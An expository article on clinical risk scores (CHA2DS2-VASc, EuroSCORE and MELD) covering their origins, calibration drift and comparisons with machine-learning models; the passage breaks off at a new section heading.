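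CHA2DS2-VASc is the most popular score for this decision in Europe. The letters stand for its items, and a 2 marks an item worth two points. The score was developed from an American one, CHADS2, and now has a successor, CHA2DS2-VA.

| Item | CHADS2 | CHA2DS2-VASc | CHA2DS2-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 | 2 | 2 |
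| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Previous stroke or similar event | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vascular disease, such as a past heart attack | – | 1 | 1 |
| Age 65 to 74 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Sex category (female) | – | 1 | – |
| Highest possible total | 6 | 9 | 8 |

A 68-year-old woman with high blood pressure and no other listed condition scores 3 on CHA2DS2-VASc, with one point each for her age, blood pressure and sex. She scores 1 on CHADS2 and 2 on CHA2DS2-VA.

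### Where the points came from

*Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001) introduced CHADS2. Its developers merged two existing schemes, gave each item one or two points, and tested the result on the records of 1,733 Americans aged 65 to 95 who had left hospital without a warfarin prescription. Over 2,121 patient-years, 94 patients returned to hospital with an ischemic stroke. The stroke rate rose about 1.5-fold with each point, from 1.9 per 100 patient-years at a score of 0 to 18.2 at a score of 6. The c-statistic was 0.82, very good for such a simple rule.

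CHADS2 classed many patients as intermediate risk, for whom guidelines allowed either warfarin or aspirin. In *Refining clinical risk stratification for predicting stroke*, Lip, Nieuwlaat and colleagues (2010) tried to shrink this group and identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely leave untreated. They added vascular disease, female sex and ages 65 to 74 to the score, again choosing the points themselves, and tested it on data from a survey of heart patients at 182 hospitals in 35 countries.

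Of the 5,333 patients in the survey, 1,577 were suitable and not taking anticoagulants. The researchers knew the one-year outcomes of only 1,084 of them, of whom 25 had had a stroke or another clot that the study counted. That is far below the 100 to 200 events that a rule of thumb recommends for testing a prediction model. Among patients known to be alive or dead but with no record of whether they had had a stroke, 24% had died, compared with 4% of those with complete records. Some of the deaths in the group without stroke records may well have been from strokes.

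With so few events, the event rates at each score were erratic. Eight of the 203 patients who scored 3 had an event (3.9%), but only 4 of the 208 who scored 4 did (1.9%). Only one patient scored 9, and that patient had an event, so the published rate for that score is 100%. CHA2DS2-VASc had a c-statistic of 0.606 (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.70), compared with 0.586 for CHADS2 divided into the same three risk groups.

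Lip and colleagues put more weight on the 103 patients who scored 0, none of whom had an event, and called them "truly low risk". But zero events among 103 people is compatible with a true rate of almost 3% a year, which would be high enough to justify treatment. Much larger studies later showed that the claim was broadly right. The middle group did shrink, to 15% of patients, mainly because the new score classed more people as high risk: 76%, compared with 45% under CHADS2 with the same cut-offs.

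### Why crude points can work

Lip and colleagues also ran a regression on their patients, and its results suggest that choosing points by judgement was reasonable, even though regression could have fitted them to the data. Heart failure appeared to lower the risk (odds ratio 0.72), high blood pressure made no difference (1.01), and being female mattered more than a previous stroke (2.53 against 2.22). Only the figure for female sex was statistically significant. A score with these weights would have taken points away from patients with heart failure because of chance patterns in 25 events.

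The psychologist Robyn Dawes had described the general result in 1979. He compared regression with a much cruder method that involved putting every predictor on the same scale, deciding which direction was bad, and adding them up with equal weights. Predictions made with equal weights correlated 0.60 with graduate students' grades, compared with 0.57 for regression weights tested on new students. For later ratings by teachers, the correlations were 0.48 with equal weights and 0.38 with regression.

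Part of the reason is that weights can be wrong by a factor of two and still rank patients in almost the same order. If two unrelated predictors on the same scale have ideal weights of 2 and 1, a total that weights them equally has a correlation of (2 + 1) / √(5 × 2), or about 0.95, with the ideal total. The correlation is even higher if the predictors tend to occur together, as diabetes and high blood pressure do. Equal weights also can't overfit, because they aren't estimated from the data, and this makes a simple score robust when it is used at a new hospital.

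Dawes's result holds only if someone already knows which predictors matter and in which direction they point, and if no single predictor matters far more than the rest. With plenty of data, regression can predict clearly better than equal weights. In Dawes's largest example, the diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients, regression scored 0.46 and equal weights scored 0.34. Adding up points also works badly when the effect of one item depends on another, which later became the objection to the point for female sex. Equal weights can rank patients but don't give percentages, so the stroke rate for each total still has to come from data.

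### One score, many stroke rates

In larger studies, the scores have ranked patients by stroke risk with modest but steady accuracy. *A New Risk Scheme to Predict Ischemic Stroke and Other Thromboembolism* reports c-statistics of 0.70 for CHA2DS2-VASc and 0.69 for CHADS2 in ATRIA, an American cohort with 685 events. *Tailored Practical Management of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* reports 0.68 for both scores in another 60,594 patients. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* (Teppo, Lip and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual figure at about 0.65. The 0.82 first reported for CHADS2 was not typical. Differences in the patients and in how researchers counted strokes are more likely causes of the drop than overfitting, which can't explain much of it because nobody had fitted the points to the patients in that first study.

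The stroke rates are much less consistent. The table gives events per 100 patients per year at each CHA2DS2-VASc score in the 2010 study, in ATRIA, and in the first and last years of the Finnish records that Teppo and colleagues analysed. Those records cover 144,879 newly diagnosed patients.

| Score | Europe, 2003–2004 | ATRIA | Finland, 2007–2008 | Finland, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
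| 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.66 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.80 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.31 | 12.9 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 4.77 | 21.0 | 13.3 |

Quinn, Severdija and colleagues (2018), in *Methodologic Differences Across Studies of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, examined why stroke rates differed across nine cohorts with nearly 500,000 patients in total. Overall stroke rates without anticoagulants ranged from 0.45% to 7.03% a year. Even two studies of the same Taiwanese insurance records reported different rates, 1.28% and 3.71%. Cohorts of hospital inpatients had rates 2.6 times those of outpatient cohorts, and studies that did not check their recorded strokes against clinical notes had rates about four times those of studies that did. Quinn and colleagues could not separate the effects of these features because they had only nine cohorts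 and several of the features occurred together.

Some of the differences come from how patients were scored and which events were counted. In the Danish registry, which had the highest stroke rate, patients got the point for heart failure only if they were also taking a particular type of diuretic, and the point for high blood pressure only if they were taking two kinds of blood pressure drug. Danes with milder disease therefore scored lower than they would have elsewhere, and the patients at any given score were sicker. The Danish study also counted clots in the lungs and limbs as events.

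This matters for treatment because Quinn and colleagues cite decision analyses in which anticoagulants start to do more good than harm at a stroke risk somewhere between 0.9% and 2% a year. At a score of 2, the ATRIA rate is just below that range and the recent Finnish rate is above it. Among 1,000 such patients, a drug that prevents two-thirds of strokes would prevent about 6 a year at the ATRIA rate and 17 at the Finnish rate, but would cause about the same amount of bleeding in both cases.

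Sachin Shah and colleagues found that the best score at which to start treatment in 33,434 patients was 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on which study's stroke rates they used (HealthDay News, 2018). An editorial quoted in ACP Internist's *Benefit of anticoagulation for stroke prevention may vary in patients with afib* (2018) advised doctors to use the usual cut-off as a starting point for assessing each patient. Stroke risk is just as uncertain at low scores. MDedge describes a Swedish study in which the yearly risk at a score of 1 was 0.5% to 0.7% in men and 0.1% to 0.2% in women, depending on the definition of stroke. Earlier studies had reported risks from 0.6% to more than 2%.

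### Why doctors trusted it anyway

Guidelines did much to spread the score. Lip and colleagues published CHA2DS2-VASc in 2010, and European guideline writers adopted it the same year, according to *Predictive value of CHA2DS2-VASc score in radial artery occlusion*. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* reports that the 2006 American guideline mentioned CHADS2 without recommending it for treatment decisions, and that American guideline writers endorsed CHA2DS2-VASc only in 2014, after other groups had validated it extensively.

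It was also easy to use, because a doctor can add up the points in seconds from facts already in the notes. The ATRIA researchers built a more detailed score that ranked their patients slightly better, with a c-statistic of 0.73, but Teppo and colleagues say the complexity of such scores has kept doctors from using them at the bedside.

The strongest support for using CHA2DS2-VASc comes from randomised trials showing that anticoagulants, the treatment it guides, prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. Compared with warfarin, newer anticoagulants reduced strokes and similar events by 19% and halved bleeding inside the skull in trials with 71,683 patients. The ESC guideline gives the evidence for treating patients at raised risk its top grade, A, but gives the evidence for the score threshold that defines raised risk its lowest, C. It also calls the scores' discrimination relatively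 poor and notes a lack of trial evidence that using them improves care.

Poor ranking does less harm here than it would elsewhere, because the default is to treat. The score only has to identify the few patients who can do without the drug. In Finland in 2017–2018, 6% of new patients scored 0 on CHA2DS2-VA and 12% scored 1. The other 82% or so qualified for treatment whatever their exact score. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, attributes the score's adoption to its reliability in identifying people at low risk. The evidence above supports this, since patients who scored 0 had well under one stroke per 100 a year in all the large cohorts.

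So the evidence supports the claim that a score of 0 means a low risk and that higher scores generally mean higher risks, but it does not give a dependable percentage for a score of 2. Wide use by hospitals adds little to this evidence, because a hospital that follows a guideline is relying on the committee's judgement without checking it. Wide use even makes the score harder to check, because the risk without treatment can be measured only in untreated patients. In Finland, the share of patients who started an anticoagulant during the first year of follow-up rose from 20% to 68% in a decade.

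### Dropping the point for female sex

In 2024 the ESC recommended CHA2DS2-VA, which leaves out sex. Australian and New Zealand guidelines had done so in 2018. Being female seems to raise the risk mainly in older women or those with other risk factors, so adding a point for every woman was wrong for many of them. Earlier European guidelines had offset this point by setting the treatment threshold one point higher for women. The 68-year-old with high blood pressure therefore just meets the threshold under both rules, with a score of 3 when it was 3 and a score of 2 now that it is 2. The ESC also argued that the sex item complicated practice and left out non-binary and transgender patients.

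The Finnish data suggest that the effect of sex has faded. Teppo and colleagues sorted patients into three groups by predicted risk, with cutoffs at 1% and 2% a year, and counted how often each score put people who later had a stroke in a higher group and the others in a lower one. The version that includes sex did better in 2007–2008, but by 2017–2018 the version without it was slightly better.

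In *Risk of ischemic stroke and utility of CHA2DS2‐VASc score*, however, Tomasdottir, Friberg and colleagues (2019) followed 231,077 untreated Swedish patients from 2006 to 2014 and found a stroke rate 1.53 times as high in women as in men, after adjusting for the score's other items. The women's median age was 82, against 75 for the men, and the score's broad age bands may not fully correct for that difference. The evidence for the new version also has gaps. MDCalc notes that one of the main studies behind it excluded everyone aged 75 or over and everyone with a previous stroke, the two groups to whom the score gives double points. The largest early comparison of the two versions, by Korean researchers, was later retracted.

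American guideline writers took a different approach in 2023. José Joglar, the guideline's first author, told The Hospitalist that they wanted to move away from the score as the main test and towards the patient's level of risk, with female sex as a modifier. This is sensible in principle, but it depends on the yearly risk percentages, which are the least certain part of the score.

### Machine learning alternatives

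CHA2DS2-VASc ranks patients by risk with only modest accuracy, so machine learning has room to improve on it. *Machine Learning and Arrhythmia*, a 2025 review, describes a neural network, developed from the insurance records of 754,949 Koreans, with a c-statistic of 0.727, against 0.651 for CHA2DS2-VASc. In another comparison, machine learning reached 0.654 and CHA2DS2-VASc 0.535. These are real gains, but *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Stroke Prognosis and Prediction in Atrial Fibrillation* pooled 13 studies and found a c-statistic of 0.68 for machine learning, about what CHA2DS2-VASc achieves in the cohorts where it performs better.

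In *Integration of clinical data with scanned ECGs using deep learning methods*, a study from India, Yu, Azariah and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on clinical facts and scanned paper ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. Dawes's method could not be used for this task, because nobody could set equal weights for the pixels of an ECG. The network's c-statistic was 0.816, compared with 0.666 for CHA2DS2-VASc.

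But only 631 of the registry's 3,421 patients had usable scans and a year of follow-up, and 25 of them had a stroke, the same number as in the 2010 study. Lip is an author of both papers. Yu and colleagues held back 190 patients for testing, and their published figures imply that 10 of these had a stroke. At the chosen cut-off, the network flagged four patients, three of them correctly, and missed the other seven strokes, but a rule for withholding anticoagulants needs to miss almost none. A different cut-off would catch more strokes, but ten are too few to estimate how many false alarms it would produce. Nobody has yet tested the network on patients from outside the registry.

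*Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* recommends that AI models be tested on new patients and then in a randomised trial before doctors rely on them. This is good advice, although CHA2DS2-VASc entered the guidelines without such a trial.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for predicting stroke*, chose a more useful target population, patients who score 0 or 1 on CHA2DS2-VA, for whom the treatment decision is still open. They compared 82 such patients who had had a stroke with 164 similar patients who had not, all from one Chinese hospital. A third of the patients had had a stroke because the researchers fixed the ratio at one to two. A model built on these data can rank patients by risk, but the choice of treatment depends on yearly risk, which can't be estimated from the model without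 outside figures on how common stroke is.

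## EuroSCORE: how predictions go out of date

EuroSCORE (European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation) estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Every hospital knows which of its patients died there, so these predictions are much easier to check than predictions of stroke risk, which are hard to check when most of the patients take a drug that prevents strokes. Researchers have used national registers to compare EuroSCORE's predictions with the results year by year, and to work out how and why it went out of date.

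The developers built EuroSCORE from data on 13,302 patients, collected in eight European countries between September and December 1995, according to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*. They published the score in 1999 with 17 items, including age, kidney function, earlier heart surgery and whether the operation was an emergency. At first, surgeons added up points for these items to estimate a patient's risk. The points underestimated risk in the sickest patients, so in 2003 the developers also published the full logistic regression, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*.

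Surgeons quote the percentage to patients who are deciding whether to have an operation. Doctors also use it to choose between open surgery, a less invasive procedure through a blood vessel, and drugs alone. Such scores also make it possible to compare surgeons and hospitals whose patients are not equally sick, according to Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*. The number of deaths among each surgeon's patients is compared with the number predicted for those patients. *Rethinking Preoperative Risk Evaluation* reports that Austria requires this kind of quality check with the current version, EuroSCORE II.

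### Ten years of British operations

Hickey and colleagues, as summarised by Van Calster and colleagues, examined 317,292 operations from a British and Irish register, carried out between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.73. By the end it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the 2.8% who died, a ratio of 0.37. The c-statistic, which measures how well the score ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

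Mortality fell by about a third over the decade, even as patients' predicted risk rose. If the ratio of actual to predicted deaths had stayed at 0.73, mortality at the end of the decade would have been about 5.6%, twice the actual rate. With about 32,000 operations a year, the difference is nearly 900 deaths annually. In 2006, Bhatti, Grayson and colleagues had already reported that the score predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred in northwest England.

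Errors of this size can do harm. A patient who is told the risk is 10% when it is nearer 4% may refuse an operation that would help. A hospital might also offer an experimental procedure only to patients whose predicted risk from ordinary surgery is above 20%. At the 2011 ratio, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% really faced about 7%, so the experimental procedure could well have been more dangerous. Comparisons of surgeons also fail, because a surgeon whose patients died at twice the national rate would have had a ratio of about 0.74 and still looked better than expected.

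### Correcting a quoted risk

The simplest correction is to multiply each patient's predicted risk by the surgical unit's own observed-to-expected ratio, as Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) advise surgeons to do in *EuroSCORE II*. They recommend calculating the ratio from at least a year of operations. With the British ratio of 0.37, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 3.7%.

Multiplication can push high risks above 100%. In a unit with a ratio of 1.3, a predicted risk of 80% would become 104%. Adjusting the intercept of the regression avoids this. On the log odds scale, the average prediction of 7.6% and the actual 2.8% are about 1.05 apart. Subtracting 1.05 from every patient's log odds turns 10% into 3.7%, as multiplication does, but turns 60% into 34% rather than 22%.

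Both methods keep the original relative weights of the risk factors, which worked well for the Framingham equations in British men but is less safe for EuroSCORE. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) found that some weights had gone out of date more than others. The extra risk from an operation's urgency stayed fairly steady, while poor heart function and surgery on the thoracic aorta (the main artery in the chest) became less dangerous than the original weights implied. A patient whose 10% predicted risk came mostly from aortic surgery should therefore have a lower corrected risk than one whose 10% came mostly from urgency.

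Re-estimating all the weights solves this problem but needs a lot of data. In *Improved Prediction by Dynamic Modeling*, Siregar, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) used Dutch operations from 2007 to 2012 to compare six ways of updating EuroSCORE, ranging from changing only the intercept to re-estimating everything. They tested each on the following year's patients. All six brought the average prediction closer to the actual death rate and ranked patients about equally well. But in small groups, such as patients having an aortic valve replaced, extensive updating from one year of data gave worse predictions than the old score, probably because there were too few deaths to estimate so many weights. For these groups, they recommend using several years of data or a Bayesian method, which starts from the old weights and moves them only as far as the new data justify.

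### Why the predictions drifted

Better care is probably the main reason EuroSCORE's predictions went out of date. The score doesn't include the year of the operation, so two patients with the same risk factors, one in 1995 and one in 2011, get the same prediction regardless of improvements in surgery, anaesthesia and intensive care. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of British operations, reports that hospital mortality among patients in their eighties halved to 4.4%, while their average predicted risk remained high.

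The patients also got older, with their average age in the register data rising from 64.6 to 67.2 years. An older population need not make a score less well calibrated, because predicted and observed deaths rise together if the score assigns the right risk to each age. It causes errors when the weight for age is wrong or the relationship between age and risk has changed. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* suggests that people having surgery may now be fitter for their age. The data that Nashef and colleagues collected in 2010 fit this idea. When age was considered on its own, each year above 60 added 0.049 to the log odds of death, compared with more than 0.06 in 1995.

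The mix of operations also changed. Coronary bypass surgery on its own fell from 67.5% of operations at the start of the British study to 51.2% at the end. The original score had only a crude item for anything more than a simple bypass, and surgeons complained to Nashef that replacing a valve counted the same as replacing a valve and adding five bypass grafts. An item like this can be accurate on average for the operations done in 1995 but become inaccurate as the mix changes.

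Some of the apparent drift may come from record-keeping and the choice of outcome, though these seem unlikely to explain most of it. Surgeons whose results are compared with predictions have a reason to write down every risk factor, and Nashef conceded at the meeting where EuroSCORE II was presented that all models are open to gaming. EuroSCORE II counts only deaths in the hospital where the operation took place, because barely half the patients in its data had a known outcome at 30 days. A hospital that transfers patients elsewhere sooner will therefore record fewer deaths, even if just as many patients die. Among patients whose 90-day outcome was known, 4.8% died in the hospital and 6.3% died either there or within 90 days.

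### EuroSCORE II

Nashef and colleagues rebuilt the score from 22,381 patients at 154 hospitals in 43 countries, all of whom had surgery within the same 12 weeks of 2010. The new version is a logistic regression with 18 items. Take a 70-year-old man with moderately reduced kidney function who gets breathless on light exertion, needs an urgent valve replacement and has no other risk factors. His score is

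log odds of death = -5.325 + 0.314 (age) + 0.304 (kidneys) + 0.296 (breathlessness) + 0.317 (urgent) + 0.006 (valve operation) = -4.088

which is a risk of about 1.7%. If he had had heart surgery before, that would add 1.119 and raise his risk to 4.9%.

The developers held back a random quarter of the patients for testing. The new score predicted that 3.95% of them would die, and 4.18% did, with a c-statistic of 0.81. The old score still had a c-statistic of 0.79 in the 2010 data, so the update mainly corrected the predicted percentages. The test patients came from the same hospitals and the same 12 weeks as the others, so the test could not show how long the correction would last, and Nashef and colleagues acknowledged that "no model is future-proof".

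EuroSCORE II did less well in the next test. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023), van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues applied it to 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019 and found that it overestimated mortality for every major type of operation. For bypass surgery performed alone, it predicted mortality of about 1.5%, but about 1% of patients died.

| Score | Patients | Predicted mortality | Observed mortality | Observed-to-expected ratio |
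|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original EuroSCORE | British and Irish register, 2001 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| Original EuroSCORE | British and Irish register, 2011 | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |
| Original EuroSCORE | 43 countries, 2010 | 7.6% | 3.9% | 0.52 |
| EuroSCORE II | 43 countries, 2010, held-back quarter | 3.95% | 4.18% | 1.06 |
| EuroSCORE II | Netherlands, 2013–2019, three-month periods | 3.4% to 4.2% | 1.9% to 3.6% | 0.50 to 0.95 |

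The Dutch result is somewhat different from the old problem of predictions going out of date. The score's performance did not change much over the seven years, even though the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%. Dutch hospitals probably had lower mortality from the start than the average hospital in the 43 countries. The original score's ratios around 2010, 0.37 in the British and Irish register and 0.52 across the 43 countries, also suggest differences between places. The Dutch figures are somewhat uncertain because more than a third of the patients had at least one missing value, which the researchers filled in statistically. Van Dijk and colleagues also cite a study of patients in their eighties in which EuroSCORE II underestimated mortality, so its predictions are not too high everywhere.

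Nashef told the 2011 meeting that work on a third version had already started. The EuroSCORE website says that the model "again needs recalibration" and invites hospitals to contribute data, but in 2026 its current calculator was still the 2012 version. Others have made their own updates. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120 day mortality* (2026) describes a version for bypass surgery, based on 45,016 Dutch operations. In 16,374 Swedish operations, this version's predictions of death within 120 days were closer to the actual results than those of EuroSCORE II.

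### Does machine learning drift less?

If mortality falls for reasons that the inputs don't record, such as better care, a regression and a machine learning model will both overestimate it. But a flexible model might handle changes in the mix of patients better. Suppose patients with both diabetes and heart failure have a 12% risk of some complication, but a regression that adds a fixed amount for each illness predicts 18%. If 2% of patients have both illnesses, this error raises the average prediction by 0.12 percentage points. If the share grows to 20%, the error raises the average by 1.2 points. A model that had learned the correct risk for the combination would not drift for this reason.

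Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, found some support for this among American veterans. They built seven models to predict kidney injury in hospital, using admissions from 2003, and tested them on each of the next nine years. The c-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75. Kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and all the models overestimated it. The overestimate grew over the years for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network.

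*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis on the same hospitals, also covers death within 30 days of admission. For that outcome, one type of regression, penalised regression, drifted about as little as the random forest. Penalised regression keeps the coefficients small unless the data strongly support large ones. So even in the data most favourable to machine learning, the method used to fit the regression affected how much it drifted.

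In heart surgery, Benedetto, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Can machine learning improve mortality prediction following cardiac surgery?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used 28,761 operations at one Bristol centre, built their models on those from 1996 to 2011 and tested them on those from 2011 to 2017. To measure drift, they split the test period in two and compared a misfit statistic, which is larger when predicted and observed deaths disagree more. It rose by about 19% for a regression refitted to the Bristol data, 27% for a random forest and 179% for a neural network. (The paper prints 15.9%, 21.2% and 64.2%, because it divides each rise by the later value instead of the earlier one.)

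These percentages are weak evidence. The two halves of the test period contained only 102 and 105 deaths. The statistic rose from 12.5 to 14.8 for the regression, from 15.5 to 19.7 for the random forest and from 2.5 to 7.0 for the neural network. With the usual ten risk groups, it has a standard deviation of about 4 even for a perfectly calibrated model, so chance could easily produce all three increases. The neural network had the lowest misfit in both halves, and its percentage increase was large mainly because it started from a low value.

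The results of a much larger British study depend on the measure. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used data from 227,087 operations, training their models on those from 2012 to 2016 and testing them on those from January 2017 to March 2019. The refitted regression was the only model whose calibration did not get significantly worse. The random forest was the only one that kept its net benefit, a measure that weighs correctly flagged patients against false alarms. On a score combining five measures, EuroSCORE II declined fastest when the researchers drew a trend line through all 27 months, but least when they compared the first three months of 2017 with the first three of 2019.

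The changes were also tiny. The neural network's average calibration error grew by about 0.14 percentage points over the whole test period, compared with a death rate of 2.8%. Dong and colleagues report very small p-values for such differences, but their tests treated 1,000 resamples of the same patients as separate observations, which makes small differences look far more certain than they are.

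The average calibration error they report for EuroSCORE II, about 36 percentage points, can't be right as it stands, because the score predicted an average risk of only about 3%. The researchers may have rescaled the score before testing it. Their finding that EuroSCORE II came last on the combined measure is therefore poor evidence about the percentages doctors actually see.

Newer studies have not settled the question. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed neural networks at two German hospitals. The models' ranking of patients stayed stable for years. Calibration shifted for the models of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and delirium, but not for those of kidney injury, although all used the same method. The study did not compare the networks with a regression model. Several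 of the researchers worked for the company Dedalus HealthCare.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports an experiment from Hong Kong in which researchers trained boosted trees separately on each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. The c-statistic was 0.852 with the 2008 data and 0.878 with the 2017 data, so using training data nine years older lowered it by less than 0.03. But the c-statistic measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the original EuroSCORE had also continued to rank patients well.

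*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025), a review of models for chronic disease, reports mixed results on whether regression or tree-based models are better calibrated. Across 38 Japanese hospitals, a regression model for predicting readmission kept a calibration slope near the ideal of 1 in later years, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. In dialysis patients, boosted trees did better, with a slope of 1.15 compared with 1.57 for regression. The review did not formally assess the quality of the studies, so counting the results on each side would not tell us much.

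### What could explain the disagreement

The results probably differ partly because different things changed in different hospitals. The kidney injury study linked the growing overestimates to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between methods to changes in how strongly each risk factor predicted it. The thesis found that random forests, neural networks and penalised regression were also less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. In British heart surgery the largest change was a general fall in mortality, which gives a flexible model no obvious advantage. The German results also suggest that the outcome being predicted can matter more than the algorithm.

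The length of the test also matters. Differences had nine years to build up in the study by Davis and colleagues, and a little over two in the one by Dong and colleagues. A short test may show mostly seasonal changes and chance. Small numbers of deaths make this worse, especially for flexible models, which need more data to learn combinations of risk factors reliably.

The comparison also depends on which regression the researchers choose. The original EuroSCORE used patients from 1995, so a machine learning model built on patients from 2012 to 2016 has newer data as well as a different method. Refitting the regression to the same patients removes the difference in data, and penalising it can reduce drift further. A fair test would compare several well-fitted models on the same patients for many years, with enough events in each year, and report the actual gap between predicted and observed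 risk. Davis and colleagues come closest to this. Their results favour machine learning for kidney injury, but they do not show that it would have kept EuroSCORE accurate through a general fall in mortality.

### Is machine learning more accurate to begin with?

The heart surgery studies also compared how well the models rank patients. The table gives the c-statistics in the test periods.

| Model | Bristol, 2011–2017 (Benedetto and colleagues) | UK, 2017–2019 (Dong and colleagues) |
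|---|---|---|
| Original EuroSCORE | 0.76 | – |
| EuroSCORE II | 0.77 | 0.800 |
| Refitted regression | 0.80 | 0.819 |
| Neural network | 0.77 | 0.813 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.835 |
| Boosted trees | – | 0.834 |

In Bristol, the refitted regression and the random forest did equally well. In the national data, the random forest beat EuroSCORE II by 0.035, but refitting the regression to the same patients gained 0.019. More than half the improvement therefore came from newer, local data, and a hospital could get that much and keep a formula that anyone can read.

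In an August 2026 review of heart surgery models, Magouliotis and colleagues cite a comparison in more than 220,000 adults from a national database. Boosted trees and random forests had a c-statistic of about 0.83, and EuroSCORE II had about 0.82. Among 100 pairs of patients in which one died and one survived, the newer models would give the higher risk to the patient who died in about one more pair than EuroSCORE II would. The newer models did not improve calibration. A net benefit analysis favoured the boosted trees, but the researchers who made the comparison judged the clinical effect modest.

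The same review cites a 2019 systematic review of clinical prediction models in general, which found no consistent advantage of machine learning over logistic regression when researchers developed and tested both to comparable standards. In the national heart surgery data, however, tree-based models had a small but fairly clear advantage in ranking. The label "machine learning" is therefore a poor guide to which of two models will be more accurate.

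Magouliotis and colleagues give a plausible reason for the small gains here. Heart surgery scores use a short list of facts that experts chose because they predict death, and simple addition already captures most of their predictive value. Flexible models have more to gain from images, continuous monitoring signals and other data that are hard to reduce to a few items.

Magouliotis and colleagues also warn that some of the reported gains come from comparing new models with a score that performs poorly. For example, EuroSCORE II greatly underestimates deaths after surgery for a tear in the first part of the aorta, and doctors have a separate score for those patients. Beating EuroSCORE II in this group therefore doesn't show that a new model is better than the score a surgeon would actually use. Few of the machine learning studies they examined tested much more than how well a model ranks patients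 by risk, and hospitals use few of the models on patients outside the original research data.

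## Sharing out donor livers: MELD and the Transplant Benefit Score

EuroSCORE kept ranking patients well even as its percentages became badly wrong. Ranking matters most when doctors share out donor livers, because it decides who gets the next one. About 700 people are on the UK waiting list, and BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that 69 died in one year before they could have a transplant. If a score places one patient too high, someone else waits longer and may die.

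American hospitals rank patients by how soon they are likely to die without a transplant, using a score called MELD. Since 2018 Britain has ranked most patients by how much a particular liver would extend their lives, using the Transplant Benefit Score. Both scores come from regressions, and researchers have found serious faults in them.

### Three blood tests

The developers of MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) did not have waiting lists in mind. They built it on a small group of patients who were having a different procedure, a shunt to relieve pressure in the veins around the liver. In February 2002 the American transplant network began using it to rank the whole country's waiting list. *Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* gives the formula:

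MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre. Bilirubin is a yellow waste product that a failing liver clears poorly. The INR measures how slowly blood clots, and it rises in liver disease because the liver makes most clotting proteins. Creatinine is a muscle waste product that the kidneys remove, and advanced liver disease often damages the kidneys.

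For a patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.5, the MELD score is 5.2 + 7.8 + 3.9, plus a constant of 6.4, or about 23. Doubling the bilirubin would add 2.6 points, doubling the creatinine 6.6 and doubling the INR 7.8. Patients with higher scores are placed higher on the list, and the score does not include a doctor's opinion of how ill the patient looks.

Deaths on the American waiting list fell steadily after the change, according to *Experience Since MELD Implementation*. In the European countries that share organs through Eurotransplant, one-year mortality on the list fell from 20% in 2002–2005 to 10% in 2007, after MELD was introduced there. At one European centre, it fell from 18% in the year before the change to 10% in the year after. These are before-and-after comparisons, so better care or changes in who joined the list may explain part of the fall.

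MELD later became worse at ranking patients by risk. *Liver Transplantation as a Cornerstone Treatment for Acute-On-Chronic Liver Failure* describes an analysis of 120,156 Americans listed for transplant between 2002 and 2016, which found that MELD's c-statistic fell from 0.80 to 0.71. The likely reasons include changes in the causes of liver disease and a growing number of patients who deteriorate suddenly. Lowering the model's intercept, which can correct drift like EuroSCORE's, can't fix this decline because it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

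### Creatinine and women

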